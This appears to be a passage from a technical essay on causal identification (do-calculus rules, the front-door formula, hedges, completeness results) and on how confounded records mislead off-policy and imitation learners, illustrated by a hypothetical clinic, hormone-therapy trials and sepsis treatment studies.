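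The clinic's diagram has the arrows A → Y, U → A and U → Y, and the target is P(y | do(a)). A corresponds to B in the rules, and X and W are empty.

If Rule 2 applied, we could replace do(a) with the observation a, and the recorded averages of 0.54 and 0.75 would be the causal effects. The rule requires that no open path connect A and Y after the arrow out of A is deleted. The path A ← U → Y remains open, so the rule does not apply.

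Rule 3 would drop do(a), leaving P(y). The recovery rate would be 0.645 for both actions, the same as under the doctors' policy. Deleting the arrow into A removes the path through U but leaves A → Y, so Rule 3 does not apply either. Rule 1 only adds or drops observations and can't remove an intervention.

The rules can remove the do-operator if one first splits the effect by severity, as in the back-door adjustment. With U held fixed, rule 2 turns P(y | do(a), u) into P(y | a, u). Rule 3 turns P(u | do(a)) into P(u), because removing the arrow from U to A leaves only the path A → Y ← U, which is blocked by the collider Y. The result is Σᵤ P(y | a, u) · P(u).

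The formula is correct, but the analyst can't evaluate either factor because nobody recorded U. If U has two values, a model of the clinic needs seven numbers: the share of severe cases, two treatment probabilities and four recovery rates. The four proportions in the file must add up to one, so they supply only three independent numbers.

Counting unknowns does not prove that the effect is non-identifiable, because a longer derivation might still reach a formula that uses only recorded variables. Such a derivation exists for a slightly larger diagram.

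### Completeness

Pearl conjectured that the three rules could derive a formula for every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta proved this in 2006, and Shpitser and Pearl proved it independently the same year in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*.

Both proofs use an algorithm that takes a diagram and an effect and either returns a formula or reports failure. Half of the argument shows that the rules can derive any formula the algorithm returns. Huang and Valtorta's version of the algorithm works by summing out variables that don't influence the ones it keeps and splitting a distribution into factors that can be handled separately. They derive the summing operation from rule 3 and the splitting operation from rules 2 and 3, together with ordinary probability.

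The other half shows that when the algorithm fails, there are two compatible models with the same records but different effects, so no formula could be right for both. The diagram and the file then do not contain enough information to determine the effect. An analyst at the clinic who runs out of applicable rules has therefore not missed a derivation, and a more powerful calculus would not help.

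The analyst also doesn't have to search for the right sequence of rules, which is often far from obvious, because the algorithm finds the answer without it. Shpitser (2023) explains in *When does the ID algorithm fail?* that the algorithm's modern version works by removing arrows from the diagram and never has to undo a step, so its running time grows only as a low power of the number of variables.

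### The front-door formula

An effect can be identifiable even when a confounder is hidden. Suppose the treatment works only by reducing inflammation, and a blood test the next day records whether the inflammation has gone down (M = 1) or not (M = 0). M is a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome. The diagram is now A → M → Y, with U still hidden and the arrows U → A and U → Y unchanged.

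*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) lists the three conditions of Pearl's front-door criterion. Every directed path from the action to the outcome must pass through the mediator; no back-door path from the action to the mediator may be open; and holding the action fixed must block all back-door paths from the mediator to the outcome. The new diagram meets all three. The derivation, which Bareinboim and colleagues set out rule by rule, goes as follows:

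1. P(y | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | do(a)) · P(y | do(a), m). This only splits the effect by the value of M.
2. P(m | do(a)) = P(m | a), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of A, the only path from A to M is A ← U → Y ← M, which the collider at Y blocks.
3. P(y | do(a), m) = P(y | do(a), do(m)), by rule 2. Without the arrows into A and out of M, no path connects M with Y.
4. P(y | do(a), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), by rule 3. Without the arrows into A and into M, no path connects A with Y.
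5. P(y | do(m)) = Σₐ′ P(a′ | do(m)) · P(y | do(m), a′). This splits by the treatment a′ that the doctors chose.
6. P(a′ | do(m)) = P(a′), by rule 3. Without the arrow into M, the only path between M and A is again A ← U → Y ← M, blocked at Y.
7. P(y | do(m), a′) = P(y | m, a′), by rule 2. Without the arrow out of M, the only path is M ← A ← U → Y, and holding A fixed blocks it.

Putting the pieces together gives the front-door formula:

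P(y | do(a)) = Σₘ P(m | a) · Σₐ′ P(y | a′, m) · P(a′)

The derivation eliminates do(a) by introducing do(m), a hypothetical intervention on inflammation. The effect of treatment on inflammation is unconfounded. The effect of inflammation on recovery is confounded only through the doctors' choice of treatment, and because the file records that choice, back-door adjustment for treatment identifies the effect.

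For a numerical case, let inflammation go down in 75 per cent of treated and 25 per cent of untreated patients, whatever their severity. Let severe cases recover with probability 0.6 if it goes down and 0.2 if it doesn't, and mild cases with probability 0.95 and 0.75. These numbers reproduce the clinic's original table. A treated severe case, for example, recovers with probability 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5. The file, which still omits severity, now shows this:

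| | Share with inflammation down | Recovery rate if down | Recovery rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.75 | 0.635 | 0.255 |
| Untreated | 0.25 | 0.915 | 0.695 |

Half the patients were treated, so the inner sum is the plain average of each of the last two columns:

P(Y=1 | do(M=1)) = 0.5 × 0.635 + 0.5 × 0.915 = 0.775

P(Y=1 | do(M=0)) = 0.5 × 0.255 + 0.5 × 0.695 = 0.475

The outer sum weights these by how often each action brings the inflammation down:

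E[Y | do(A=1)] = 0.75 × 0.775 + 0.25 × 0.475 = 0.70

E[Y | do(A=0)] = 0.25 × 0.775 + 0.75 × 0.475 = 0.55

These are the true effects, calculated without any information about severity, not even how many values it has. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) shows that the same formula remains valid under weaker conditions than Pearl's, so it may still work for a diagram that fails his criterion.

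### Confounded components and hedges

The dashed double-headed arrows, which stand for hidden common causes, help show how the two diagrams differ. A confounded component is a set of recorded variables that these arrows join, directly or through other members of the set. Every diagram splits into confounded components in exactly one way. A and Y form one component in both clinics, and in the clinic with the blood test, M is a separate component on its own.

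For each component, the records determine how its variables would behave if someone set all the others. With the blood test, the joint distribution splits like this:

P(a, m, y) = P(m | a) × [P(a) · P(y | a, m)]

The first factor is the distribution of M when someone sets the treatment. The factor in brackets is P(a, y | do(m)), the joint distribution of treatment and recovery when someone sets the inflammation. Summing it over a gives P(y | do(m)), the inner sum of the front-door formula. This is valid because A does not affect Y once M is set.

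The original clinic has only one factor, P(a, y), and the target is P(y | do(a)). Summing over a would give P(y), the recovery rate under the doctors' policy, which is the wrong quantity because A influences Y directly within the component. Huang and Valtorta's algorithm stops here and reports failure.

The pattern that causes the failure is called a hedge. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, also from 2006, Shpitser and Pearl define it as two groups of recorded variables, one inside the other. Dashed arrows connect the variables within each group. Directed arrows within each group lead from every variable to the same end points, which either are the outcome or influence it by a route that avoids the action. Only the larger group contains the action. In the two-variable diagram, the larger group is {A, Y}, the smaller is {Y}, and the end point is Y.

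Any hedge yields a pair of models that proves non-identifiability. Shpitser and Pearl make every hidden variable a fair coin and let each recorded variable equal 1 when an odd number of its causes equal 1. The other model is the same, except that the variables in the smaller group ignore everything in the rest of the larger one. For the clinic's diagram this gives:

Parity model: A = U, Y = A ⊕ U

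Ignoring model: A = U, Y = 0

As long as A copies U, Y is always 0 in both models, so their records match. Under do(A=1), Y equals 1 half the time in the parity model and never in the ignoring model. These records violate Pearl's positivity condition because Y = 1 never occurs, but adding a little noise fixes this. If noise randomly flips Y in 10% of cases, the observed probability that Y = 1 is 0.1 in both models, while the probability under do(A=1) is 0.5 in the parity model and 0.1 in the ignoring model. Zhang and Bareinboim's exclusive-or pair has the same structure but uses biased coins.

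Shpitser and Pearl attribute a quicker test for single actions to Tian and Pearl. The effect of A on all the other recorded variables is identifiable if and only if no chain of dashed arrows connects A with one of its direct effects. In the original clinic, A's only direct effect is Y, and a dashed arrow connects the two, so the effect is non-identifiable. With the blood test, A's only direct effect is M, which has no dashed arrows, so the effect is identifiable. If severity also influenced how inflammation responds, a dashed arrow would connect A and M, and the effect on recovery would be non-identifiable.

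The published hedge criterion contained an error for effects of several actions at once. Under it, such an effect was non-identifiable if a hedge existed for any subset of the actions. Shpitser gives a counterexample in which the effect of setting A₁ and A₂ together is identifiable although the effect of setting A₂ alone is not. One member of the hedge for A₂ influences the outcome only through A₁, so setting A₁ as well blocks that influence. The correct criterion for non-identifiability requires a hedge for the joint effect itself. The algorithm was already correct, and the two versions of the criterion agree when there is one action and one outcome, as at the clinic.

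Hedges can also help an analyst choose what to measure next. In *What Should We Measure Next?*, Väänänen, Cui and colleagues (2026) start with a diagram with a non-identifiable effect and look for a single arrow that would make the effect identifiable if the variables behind it were measured. In the two-variable diagram, either arrow works. The dashed arrow stands for common causes, such as severity, and the solid arrow stands for mediators, such as inflammation. Measuring a mediator never makes back-door adjustment possible, so the analyst needs a front-door-type formula. If the action directly affects two variables that both influence the outcome, and a separate dashed arrow joins each of them to the action, measuring the variables behind any one arrow is not enough.

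In experiments, simple graphical tests found a suitable arrow in more than 99.9 per cent of the cases where one existed. But the method assumes that the new variable has no hidden confounders of its own, which would be hard to guarantee for inflammation at a real clinic.

### From single actions to policies

A target agent wants to evaluate policies, and a policy can randomise or depend on what the agent observes. If the agent sees a context W before it acts and follows the policy π(a | w), its expected reward is

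Σ_w Σₐ E[Y | do(a), w] · P(w) · π(a | w)

The agent chooses the policy π, so only the ordinary interventional quantities are unknown. Bareinboim and colleagues state that, in general, a policy's effect is identifiable from a diagram exactly when one can identify the joint effect of the underlying single actions on the outcome and on whatever context matters for it. In the blood test example, treating a random share p of patients yields a recovery rate of 0.55 + 0.15p.

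A hedge also prevents us from identifying the value of a policy that treats patients at random. In the original clinic, treating a random share p gives a recovery rate of 0.55 + 0.15p if the severity clinic is the true model and 0.75 − 0.21p if the coin-toss clinic is. Both give 0.633 at p = 5/9, but the policy's value is still not identified, because other models compatible with the data give different rates. In one of them, no treated patient would have recovered without the treatment and no untreated patient would have recovered with it, and the same policy gives 0.317.

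Policies that use context W require the effect of treatment among patients with a given value of W, and conditioning on W can change whether that effect is identifiable. If a hidden variable confounds treatment and inflammation, and recovery depends only on inflammation, the effect of treatment on recovery is non-identifiable. Among patients with a known inflammation test result, the effect is identifiable and equal to zero, though this is little use to a doctor who has to prescribe before the test. Conditioning on a collider can instead make an identifiable effect non-identifiable.

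Shpitser and Pearl proved that the three rules are also complete for conditional effects. Their procedure uses rule 2 to turn as many of the conditioning variables as possible into interventions. The conditional effect is then identifiable if and only if the joint effect on the outcome and the remaining conditioning variables is identifiable. They had in mind treatment plans in which a doctor alternates between running tests and prescribing.

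In such a sequence, hidden confounders may be harmless. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a system with a first state W₁, a first action A₁, a second state W₂ and a second action A₂. One hidden variable affects W₁ and A₁, and another affects W₂ and A₂. The reward depends only on W₁, A₂ and chance. It is 1 with probability 0.9 when A₂ differs from W₁, and with probability 0.1 when they are equal.

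The hidden cause of A₂ leads only to W₂, a collider that blocks the path. Rule 2 then gives P(y | do(a₂), w₁) = P(y | a₂, w₁), and rule 3 gives P(w₁ | do(a₂)) = P(w₁). An agent reading the records can work out that choosing the opposite of W₁ earns 0.9 on average, without knowing why the source agent acted as it did.

### What completeness presupposes

The completeness theorems concern what can be derived from a diagram, assuming the diagram is correct. Another clinic could have the same file, including the blood test, even though its doctors assign treatment by coin toss and there is no confounding. Treatment there lowers inflammation as before but also has a direct side effect that harms recovery. The recovery rates in the front-door table are then the rates that each combination of treatment and inflammation produces. In this clinic, treating everyone yields a recovery rate of 0.54 and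 treating nobody yields 0.75, but the front-door formula still gives 0.70 and 0.55. This error can't be detected from the file. The formula is valid only if there is no arrow from A to Y, and establishing that requires knowledge of how the drug works.

The theorems also require positive probabilities. Suppose inflammation fell in every patient who took the drug and never fell in patients who didn't. The diagram would still satisfy the front-door criterion, but the formula would require the recovery rate of treated patients whose inflammation stayed up, and no such patients would exist. M would be a copy of A, leaving the analyst with the original two-variable problem. *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (2026) notes the known general result that identification can fail without positivity even when the graphical criteria hold.

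The do-calculus also assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same model. If patients on a ward infect each other, one patient's treatment affects another's recovery, and a diagram for a single patient leaves that out. In *Symmetries and Causality*, Rabel and Runge (2026) develop a broader framework for data such as time series and mixtures of datasets. They say that the do-calculus and the standard identification algorithm do not carry over to it directly. Their method matches the known results for independent draws, but its completeness beyond them is partly conjectural.

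The 2006 proofs also assume a single table that covers all the recorded variables. In *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) give what they believe is the first formal definition of completeness that doesn't depend on a particular algorithm. It requires that every identifiable effect be reachable by a sequence of do-calculus rules and standard probability steps. They confirm that the earlier theorems satisfy this definition, but prove that completeness fails when the data can be any collection of partial tables.

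Their counterexample has four recorded variables and one hidden one, in the diagram Q ← R ← U → S → T. One table covers R and S, another R and T, and a third Q and S, and the question is how Q and T vary together. The three tables always determine the answer. For a family of models in which each recorded variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correlations satisfy

corr(Q, T) = corr(Q, S) · corr(R, T) / corr(R, S)

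If R and S are uncorrelated, the right-hand side becomes 0/0, although the true answer is 0. Derivations with the do-calculus and the rules of probability use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and Kivva and colleagues prove that no single expression built from these operations is correct for every model. Finding the answer requires solving a system of linear equations. The example involves no intervention, so the gap is in how these rules combine tables. It doesn't affect the clinic, where one table contains everything on record.

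Finally, the theorems allow the equations to take any form that fits the diagram, so an analyst who knows more about the equations may be able to identify an effect that the rules alone don't identify. Suppose the clinic's file also records the day of the week. The laboratory is closed on Sundays, so the doctors can't tell how ill a patient is and toss a coin to decide on treatment. Sunday's patients are no more or less ill than others, and the day affects recovery only through treatment.

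The diagram gains an arrow from the day to A. It must keep the arrow from U to A because severity matters on the other six days. The hedge therefore remains, and the three rules yield no formula. But the analyst knows that the arrow from U to A is inactive on Sundays, which is a context-specific independence. By rule 1, P(y | do(a)) = P(y | do(a), Sunday). A diagram drawn for Sundays alone has no back-door path, so by rule 2, P(y | do(a), Sunday) = P(y | a, Sunday). The causal effects are therefore the recovery rates in Sunday's records, 0.70 with treatment and 0.55 without.

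This does not contradict completeness, because the models that prove non-identifiability include some in which severity also influences treatment on Sundays, and the analyst has ruled these out. For the same reason, proofs of non-identifiability for models with context-specific structure need new pairs of models, and *A General Identification Algorithm For Data Fusion Problems Under Systematic Selection* (2024) replaces the original hedge construction to provide them. Formulas from the standard algorithm remain valid in such models because they are a subset of those it was designed for. When the algorithm fails, however, the effect may still be identifiable.

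Knowing that the relationships are linear can also help identify an effect that the diagram alone does not determine. Suppose Y = βA + γU + noise, and the file includes an instrument Z that is independent of U and the noise. Then Cov(Z, Y) = β · Cov(Z, A), which determines β. Without an instrument, linearity may not be enough. If the file has only A and Y and everything is normally distributed, a model with β = 0 and strong confounding fits the records exactly as well as one with a large β and no confounding.

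## What goes wrong when recorded averages are used to choose actions

Often the learner has no mediator, Sunday records or other extra knowledge that would identify the causal effects. The usual approach is then to assume that the recorded averages are the causal effects. Machine learning researchers use the term off-policy learning for evaluating or improving one policy with data that a different policy produced. Its standard methods are correct under their assumptions, so to explain what goes wrong at the clinic, we have to find the assumption that fails.

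### The argument for trusting the records

The argument has four premises:

1. The outcome follows the same equation whoever chooses the action.
2. In every recorded context, the source agent took each action at least some of the time.
3. Among cases with the same recorded context, nothing else that affects the outcome influenced the source agent's choice.
4. There are enough records to estimate the averages accurately.

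If all four hold, cases that share a context but received different actions are comparable, so E[Y | do(A=a), W=w] equals E[Y | A=a, W=w]. The learner can then substitute the recorded averages for the causal effects in the formula for a policy's value and choose the policy with the highest value.

Three of the premises are true at the clinic: the patients and the drug stay the same, the doctors treated half of all patients, and the file can be as long as we like. The premise about the source agent's choice, known as no unmeasured confounding, is false. For SCMs, Bareinboim and colleagues define it as requiring that every recorded variable that influenced the action be available to the new policy, and that the unrecorded influences on the action be independent of the unrecorded influences on everything else. Severity violates the second condition because it influenced the doctors' choices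 and also affects recovery.

Whether the premise holds depends on both the records and the policy, so the same records can satisfy it for some policies but not others. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a two-stage treatment plan meant to keep patients abstinent, in which doctors choose each treatment according to the patient's recorded state. The premise holds for new policies that also use that state but fails for policies that ignore it. The learner can easily correct this failure by adjusting for the state, because it is in the records.

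A hidden variable does not by itself make the premise false. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an agent that merely sees too little with one whose data are confounded. If the clinic's doctors had not known severity, which the file does not record, severity would still affect recovery, but the recorded averages would equal the true effects, 0.70 and 0.55.

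### Three estimators, one wrong answer

Regression is the most direct way to estimate the averages. When a binary treatment is the only input, the best-fitting model of recovery predicts 0.54 for treated patients and 0.75 for untreated ones.

Inverse propensity weighting looks more promising because it was designed to correct for the source agent's preferences. It weights each recorded case by how much more often the new policy would take that action than the source agent did, π(a | w) / P(a | w). To evaluate treating everyone, the learner drops the untreated patients and gives each treated patient a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, because the doctors treated half of all patients. For 1,000 patients, this gives 2 × 270 / 1,000 = 0.54, the recorded average again. If the file included severity, the weights would be 1/0.9 for severe cases and 1/0.1 for mild ones:

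(225/0.9 + 45/0.1) / 1,000 = (250 + 450) / 1,000 = 0.70

The method is therefore fine, but it needs the doctors' treatment probability at each level of severity, and the file gives only the overall probability.

For a sequence of decisions, dynamic programming starts with the last one and computes the average reward for each action and recorded history. It then works backwards, averaging at each earlier decision over what came next in the records. With a single decision, the result is again the recorded average.

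Bareinboim and colleagues show that Bayes' rule turns the weighting formula into the dynamic programming formula. In the abstinence example, which has no hidden confounding, both give the correct value of 0.6757 for one policy. They then apply both to the example of the physician who prescribes by age, where the first drug would cure 40 per cent of patients if everyone took it. Both methods estimate its effect as 0. A fifth of the patients took the drug and none of them recovered, so weighting multiplies zero recoveries by five. Because the two methods are the same calculation in a different order, their agreement is no evidence that either is right. "Doubly robust" methods, which combine a regression with weights so that an error in one does no harm if the other is correct, don't help here either, because both parts already describe the records correctly.

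Recorded averages can hide more when decisions are made over longer sequences. In another of their examples, a manager decides each day whether to order stock, and a hidden variable affects both the order and the day's profit. The recorded profit averages 0.1 a day for every combination of stock level and order, so dynamic programming based on these averages rates all policies equally, even though the best policy would earn 0.82 a day.

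### Why the records cannot test the premise

The coin-toss clinic satisfies the premise and the severity clinic violates it, but their files are the same, so any test that uses only the file must give the same result for both.

This includes the check that machine learning relies on most, which is testing a model's predictions on held-out data. The predictions of 0.54 and 0.75 would do very well on this test, because the same doctors chose the held-out patients' treatments. The test measures how well a model predicts recovery under the doctors' policy, which the learner intends to replace.

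Bareinboim and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences. For any environment of the same kind as the store, there is another with the same recorded transitions and average rewards but different causal effects. In their alternative store, profits are pure chance and orders have no effect on them. In both stores, the future depends on the past only through the current state and action. This is the Markov property, the defining assumption of most reinforcement learning, so checking for it would not distinguish the two stores.

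Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the premise holds automatically for data from the target agent's own choices when the agent bases those choices only on what it observes and records, plus its own random numbers. If the program at the clinic tossed a coin for each patient, the estimators that failed on the doctors' file would return the true effects and could also evaluate policies the program never followed.

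The guarantee holds only if patients receive the treatment the program chose. If doctors override the program for patients who look very ill, and the log contains only the treatment given, severity again influences the recorded treatment.

### What the clinic's learner loses

A learner that chooses actions by the averages in the file stops treating patients. It predicts that 75 per cent will recover, but only 55 per cent do. That is worse than the 64.5 per cent who recovered under the doctors it learned from, and worse than the 70 per cent who would have recovered if everyone had been treated. Over 10,000 patients, the learner loses 1,500 recoveries compared with treating everyone, whereas the coin-toss experiment described earlier would have lost roughly 107. This is negative transfer, because the learner would have done better without the file.

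The learner may not correct its mistake even after observing that recovery without treatment is 0.55, 20 points lower than predicted. It has no new information about treatment, for which the recorded average is still 0.54. If it simply picks the action with the higher estimate, it will probably go on withholding a treatment that works. A learner that keeps experimenting can correct this mistake, though in Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, starting from the recorded averages in this way hurt performance.

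### Wrong values and wrong choices

The clinic's averages are wrong in two ways. They misstate how well each action works, and they put the worse action first. Only the second error changes what the learner does. The recorded gap between the actions is the true gap plus the difference between their biases:

0.54 − 0.75 = (0.70 − 0.55) + (−0.16 − 0.20) = 0.15 − 0.36 = −0.21

The bias of 0.36 reverses the ranking because it is larger than the true gap and has the opposite sign. To see how much the sign matters, suppose the doctors treat severe cases with probability q and mild ones with probability 1 − q. The recorded averages are then 0.9 − 0.4q with treatment and 0.3 + 0.5q without it.

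| Probability that a severe case gets treated (q) | Recorded average, treated | Recorded average, untreated | Recorded gap | Learner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.35 | +0.51 | Treat |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.15 | Treat |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.60 | +0.06 | Treat |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.75 | −0.21 | Do not treat |

The learner chooses correctly whenever q is below two thirds, but the file does not include q. Doctors who mostly treat mild cases (q = 0.1) would produce a bias as large as the actual doctors do, but it would exaggerate a real benefit, so the learner would still choose correctly.

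Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, build a broader argument on this distinction. They compare two models that predict how treatment will affect a person who would benefit from it. One greatly overestimates the benefit and correctly recommends treatment. The other has a smaller error but predicts a slight harm, so it wrongly recommends against treatment. They conclude that confounded data can be as good as experimental data for choosing actions, or even better, because firms often have far more confounded data and a larger sample reduces random error.

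That is plausible in their main setting, advertising, where a firm can run a small experiment to check whether the resulting decisions pay off. It is much less reassuring for a learner that has only the file. Whether the bias has reversed the ranking is itself a causal question, and the two clinics show that it can't be answered from the file alone.

A bias that leaves the ranking of recovery rates unchanged can still lead to the wrong decision when an action has drawbacks, because the size of the effect then matters too. Fernández-Loría and Provost mention a firm that sends a customer an offer only if it would raise the probability of buying by at least 1 per cent. Suppose the clinic's treatment has side effects that patients consider as bad as a 0.2 drop in the probability of recovery. The true benefit of 0.15 is too small to justify the side effects, but the recorded benefit of 0.51 in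 the table's top row would seem to justify them.

### An example of negative transfer, rechecked

Gong and colleagues illustrate negative transfer with a two-armed bandit in which an expert sees a hidden context U and the target agent does not. (Their example also has an observed context, which makes no difference to the rewards.) The rewards are as follows, with the recorded averages worked out from the expert's behaviour:

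| | Reward if U = 0 (10% of trials) | Reward if U = 1 (90% of trials) | Causal effect | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 10 |
| Arm 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |

The causal effects are 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81 for arm 0 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for arm 1. The recorded averages are instead 10 for arm 0 and 1 for arm 1, because the expert always takes the better arm for the context and so picks arm 0 only when U = 0 and arm 1 only when U = 1.

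In this example, using recorded averages in place of causal effects leads to the best policy available to an agent that cannot see U, although Gong and colleagues present it as a case where doing so leads to a bad one. The averages are biased and make the gap between the arms about ten times too large, but they still correctly rank arm 0 first. A learner that trusted them would earn 1.81 per trial, the most it can get without seeing U.

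Copying the expert fails in this example. The expert picks arm 1 in 90 per cent of trials, but an agent that always picks arm 1 earns an average of only 0.9. Picking arms at random in the expert's proportions earns 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.81 = 0.991, still far below the 1.81 from always picking the other arm. The expert's choices were good because they depended on U, and neither way of copying them uses U.

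With different rewards, the averages do mislead. Let arm 0 always pay 0.9, and let arm 1 pay 1 when U = 1 and −10 when U = 0. The expert avoids arm 1 whenever U = 0, so the loss of 10 never appears in the records. The recorded averages are 0.9 for arm 0 and 1 for arm 1, while the causal effects are 0.9 and −0.1. A learner that follows the averages picks arm 1 and gives up one unit of reward per trial on average. The expert's skill makes the records misleading, since a less skilled expert would sometimes have chosen arm 1 when U = 0 and the loss would have been recorded.

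### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The best-known medical case is hormone therapy after menopause. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, prescriptions in the United States rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992, partly because the therapy seemed to protect the heart. In a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies, women who took oestrogen and progestin had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease that other women had (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.84).

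The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combination by randomly assigning over 16,000 women to the hormones or a placebo. Coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as frequent with the hormones (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63), and stroke was 1.41 times as frequent. The investigators stopped this part of the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. A woman considering only her risk of heart disease would have chosen the hormones based on the observational studies and declined them based on the trial.

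The obvious explanation is a hidden confounder, since women who chose hormones may have been healthier or richer to begin with, but the timing of hormone use is a good rival explanation. *Point*, a commentary on study design, reports that in the trial the risk of a heart attack rose in the first years of use and then fell. The observational studies had enrolled women who were already taking hormones, most of whom had passed the period of higher risk. When researchers accounted for how long women in the Initiative's own observational study had used hormones, its results for heart disease were consistent with the trial's. According to *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, one commonly cited reason for the discrepancy is also that the observational studies compared periods of hormone use with periods without it, instead of comparing women who started hormones with women who didn't.

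Study design alone can produce large errors. *Bias in Observational Studies* analysed the Initiative's trial data on breast cancer as if they came from an observational study. Starting the follow-up later and shortening it raised the hazard ratio from 1.10 to 1.27. Letting women in the comparison group start hormones during the study raised it to 1.48, and recording length of use retrospectively raised it to 1.68.

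The women and the drugs differed too. Most participants in the trial started hormones long after menopause, and *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* describes later analyses suggesting the risks may differ for younger women. For oestrogen alone, *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* gives a coronary hazard ratio of 0.94 (0.78 to 1.14), so that part of the trial found no clear effect. The case is strong evidence that recorded comparisons can reverse a ranking, but it only weakly supports a hidden confounder as the cause.

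A comparison within a single trial removes some of these differences. Bolland, Grey and colleagues made one in *Concordance of Results from Randomized and Observational Analyses within the Same Study* (2015), using the Initiative's trial of calcium and vitamin D. The trial gave 36,282 women either supplements or a placebo, and let them take their own supplements as well. Among women who took none of their own, the assigned supplements had a hazard ratio for heart attack of 1.20 (0.97 to 1.48). In the placebo group, women who took their own supplements had a hazard ratio of 0.97 compared with women who took none. Matching these two groups on a score built from 52 recorded characteristics lowered the ratio to 0.90, further from the randomised result.

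Still, the two designs agreed to within 0.15 on five of eight outcomes, including death and fractures. The confidence intervals for heart attack overlap, so chance could explain the difference. Like the hormone users, the women who took their own supplements had started before the follow-up began.

### Treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

Treating sepsis, an extreme response to infection, is closer to the target agent's problem because researchers have used hospital records to learn whole policies for it. Doctors must repeatedly choose doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) frames this as a learning problem in which a policy maps the patient's history to the next treatment, and the policy's value is the expected total reward. Researchers can rarely try a new policy on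 many patients, so they estimate its value from the records.

In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) examined sepsis treatment policies learned by reinforcement learning and found a bias against aggressive treatment. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so treatment looks worse than it is. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) had earlier written, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, that their own policies of this kind could support clinicians' decisions and improve patients' chances of survival.

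It is unclear how much of this bias comes from hidden variables. Intensive-care records contain a good deal of information about severity, which a learner can adjust for. Some aggressive treatments are also rare in the data, which is a coverage problem, and Liu and colleagues' method flags such options. They also report that a technique called subspace learning reduces the bias. However, no technique can remove the bias from hidden variables using the records alone, and some such bias probably exists. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), which studies the first 72 hours of sepsis in the MIMIC-III database, describes it as likely that doctors used information the database lacks.

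Unrecorded decisions to move to comfort care may bias the averages in the opposite direction. When doctors and families choose comfort care for a dying patient, treatment stops and the patient usually dies soon afterwards, which makes stopping treatment look deadly and continuing it look too beneficial. Unrecorded severity makes aggressive treatment look too harmful, and without a trial or further assumptions nobody can tell which bias is larger. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) raises a further danger, that a learned policy may reproduce these withdrawals of treatment and recommend them where they are unsafe.

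## Copying an expert who saw more than the learner

A learner can also copy the expert instead of estimating what each action is worth. This is imitation learning, which Bareinboim and colleagues define as learning a policy from observational data without complete knowledge of the reward function. The records show what the expert did in each situation, often without any rewards. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, estimates how often the expert took each action in each recorded context and then acts in the same proportions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices and then looks for a policy that scores well on it. Both methods normally assume that the learner observes all the information the expert used.

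At the clinic, the target agent observes nothing about a patient before acting, so cloning the doctors means treating a random half of the patients. Of 1,000 patients, 550 would recover without treatment. Treatment raises the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points for severely ill patients and 10 for mildly ill ones.

| Policy | Severe cases treated | Mild cases treated | Recoveries per 1,000 |
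|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a random half | 250 | 250 | 550 + 50 + 25 = 625 |
| The doctors' policy | 450 | 50 | 550 + 90 + 5 = 645 |
| Treat everyone | 500 | 500 | 550 + 100 + 50 = 700 |

The copier and the doctors give the same number of treatments, but the doctors give most of theirs to the patients who benefit most. Copying their treatment rate without seeing severity therefore yields a recovery rate of 0.625, compared with the doctors' 0.645. The copier still does better than a learner that relies on the recorded averages, which has a recovery rate of 0.55. The loss from copying can be much larger, as in Gong and colleagues' bandit, where the copier received about half the reward of the better arm.

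### Matching an expert without knowing what the actions do

Records may be enough to find a policy that does as well as the expert, even if they don't determine how well any policy does. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) calls the expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the records, a policy that produces the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's in every compatible model.

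Suppose the clinic's doctors had chosen treatments using only a triage score, and the file contained the scores and treatments but not who recovered. Without outcomes, the value of a policy, here its recovery rate, is not identifiable, whatever the causal diagram. But a program that sees the score and treats the same share of patients at each score would still get the same recovery rate as the doctors, because nothing that affects recovery would have changed. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives this as a reason to use imitation when the assumptions needed to identify an effect are in doubt.

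The reverse also happens. In the front-door diagram, the effect of the action is identifiable, but the expert may be impossible to match. Zhang and colleagues construct a model in which a hidden fair coin U determines the expert's action, the mediator copies the action, and the outcome is a success when the mediator equals U. The expert always succeeds, while a learner that can't see U succeeds half the time whatever it does. (If the mediator differs from the action in 10 per cent of cases, so that the front-door formula applies, the expert succeeds with probability 0.9 and the formula correctly gives 0.5 for either action.)

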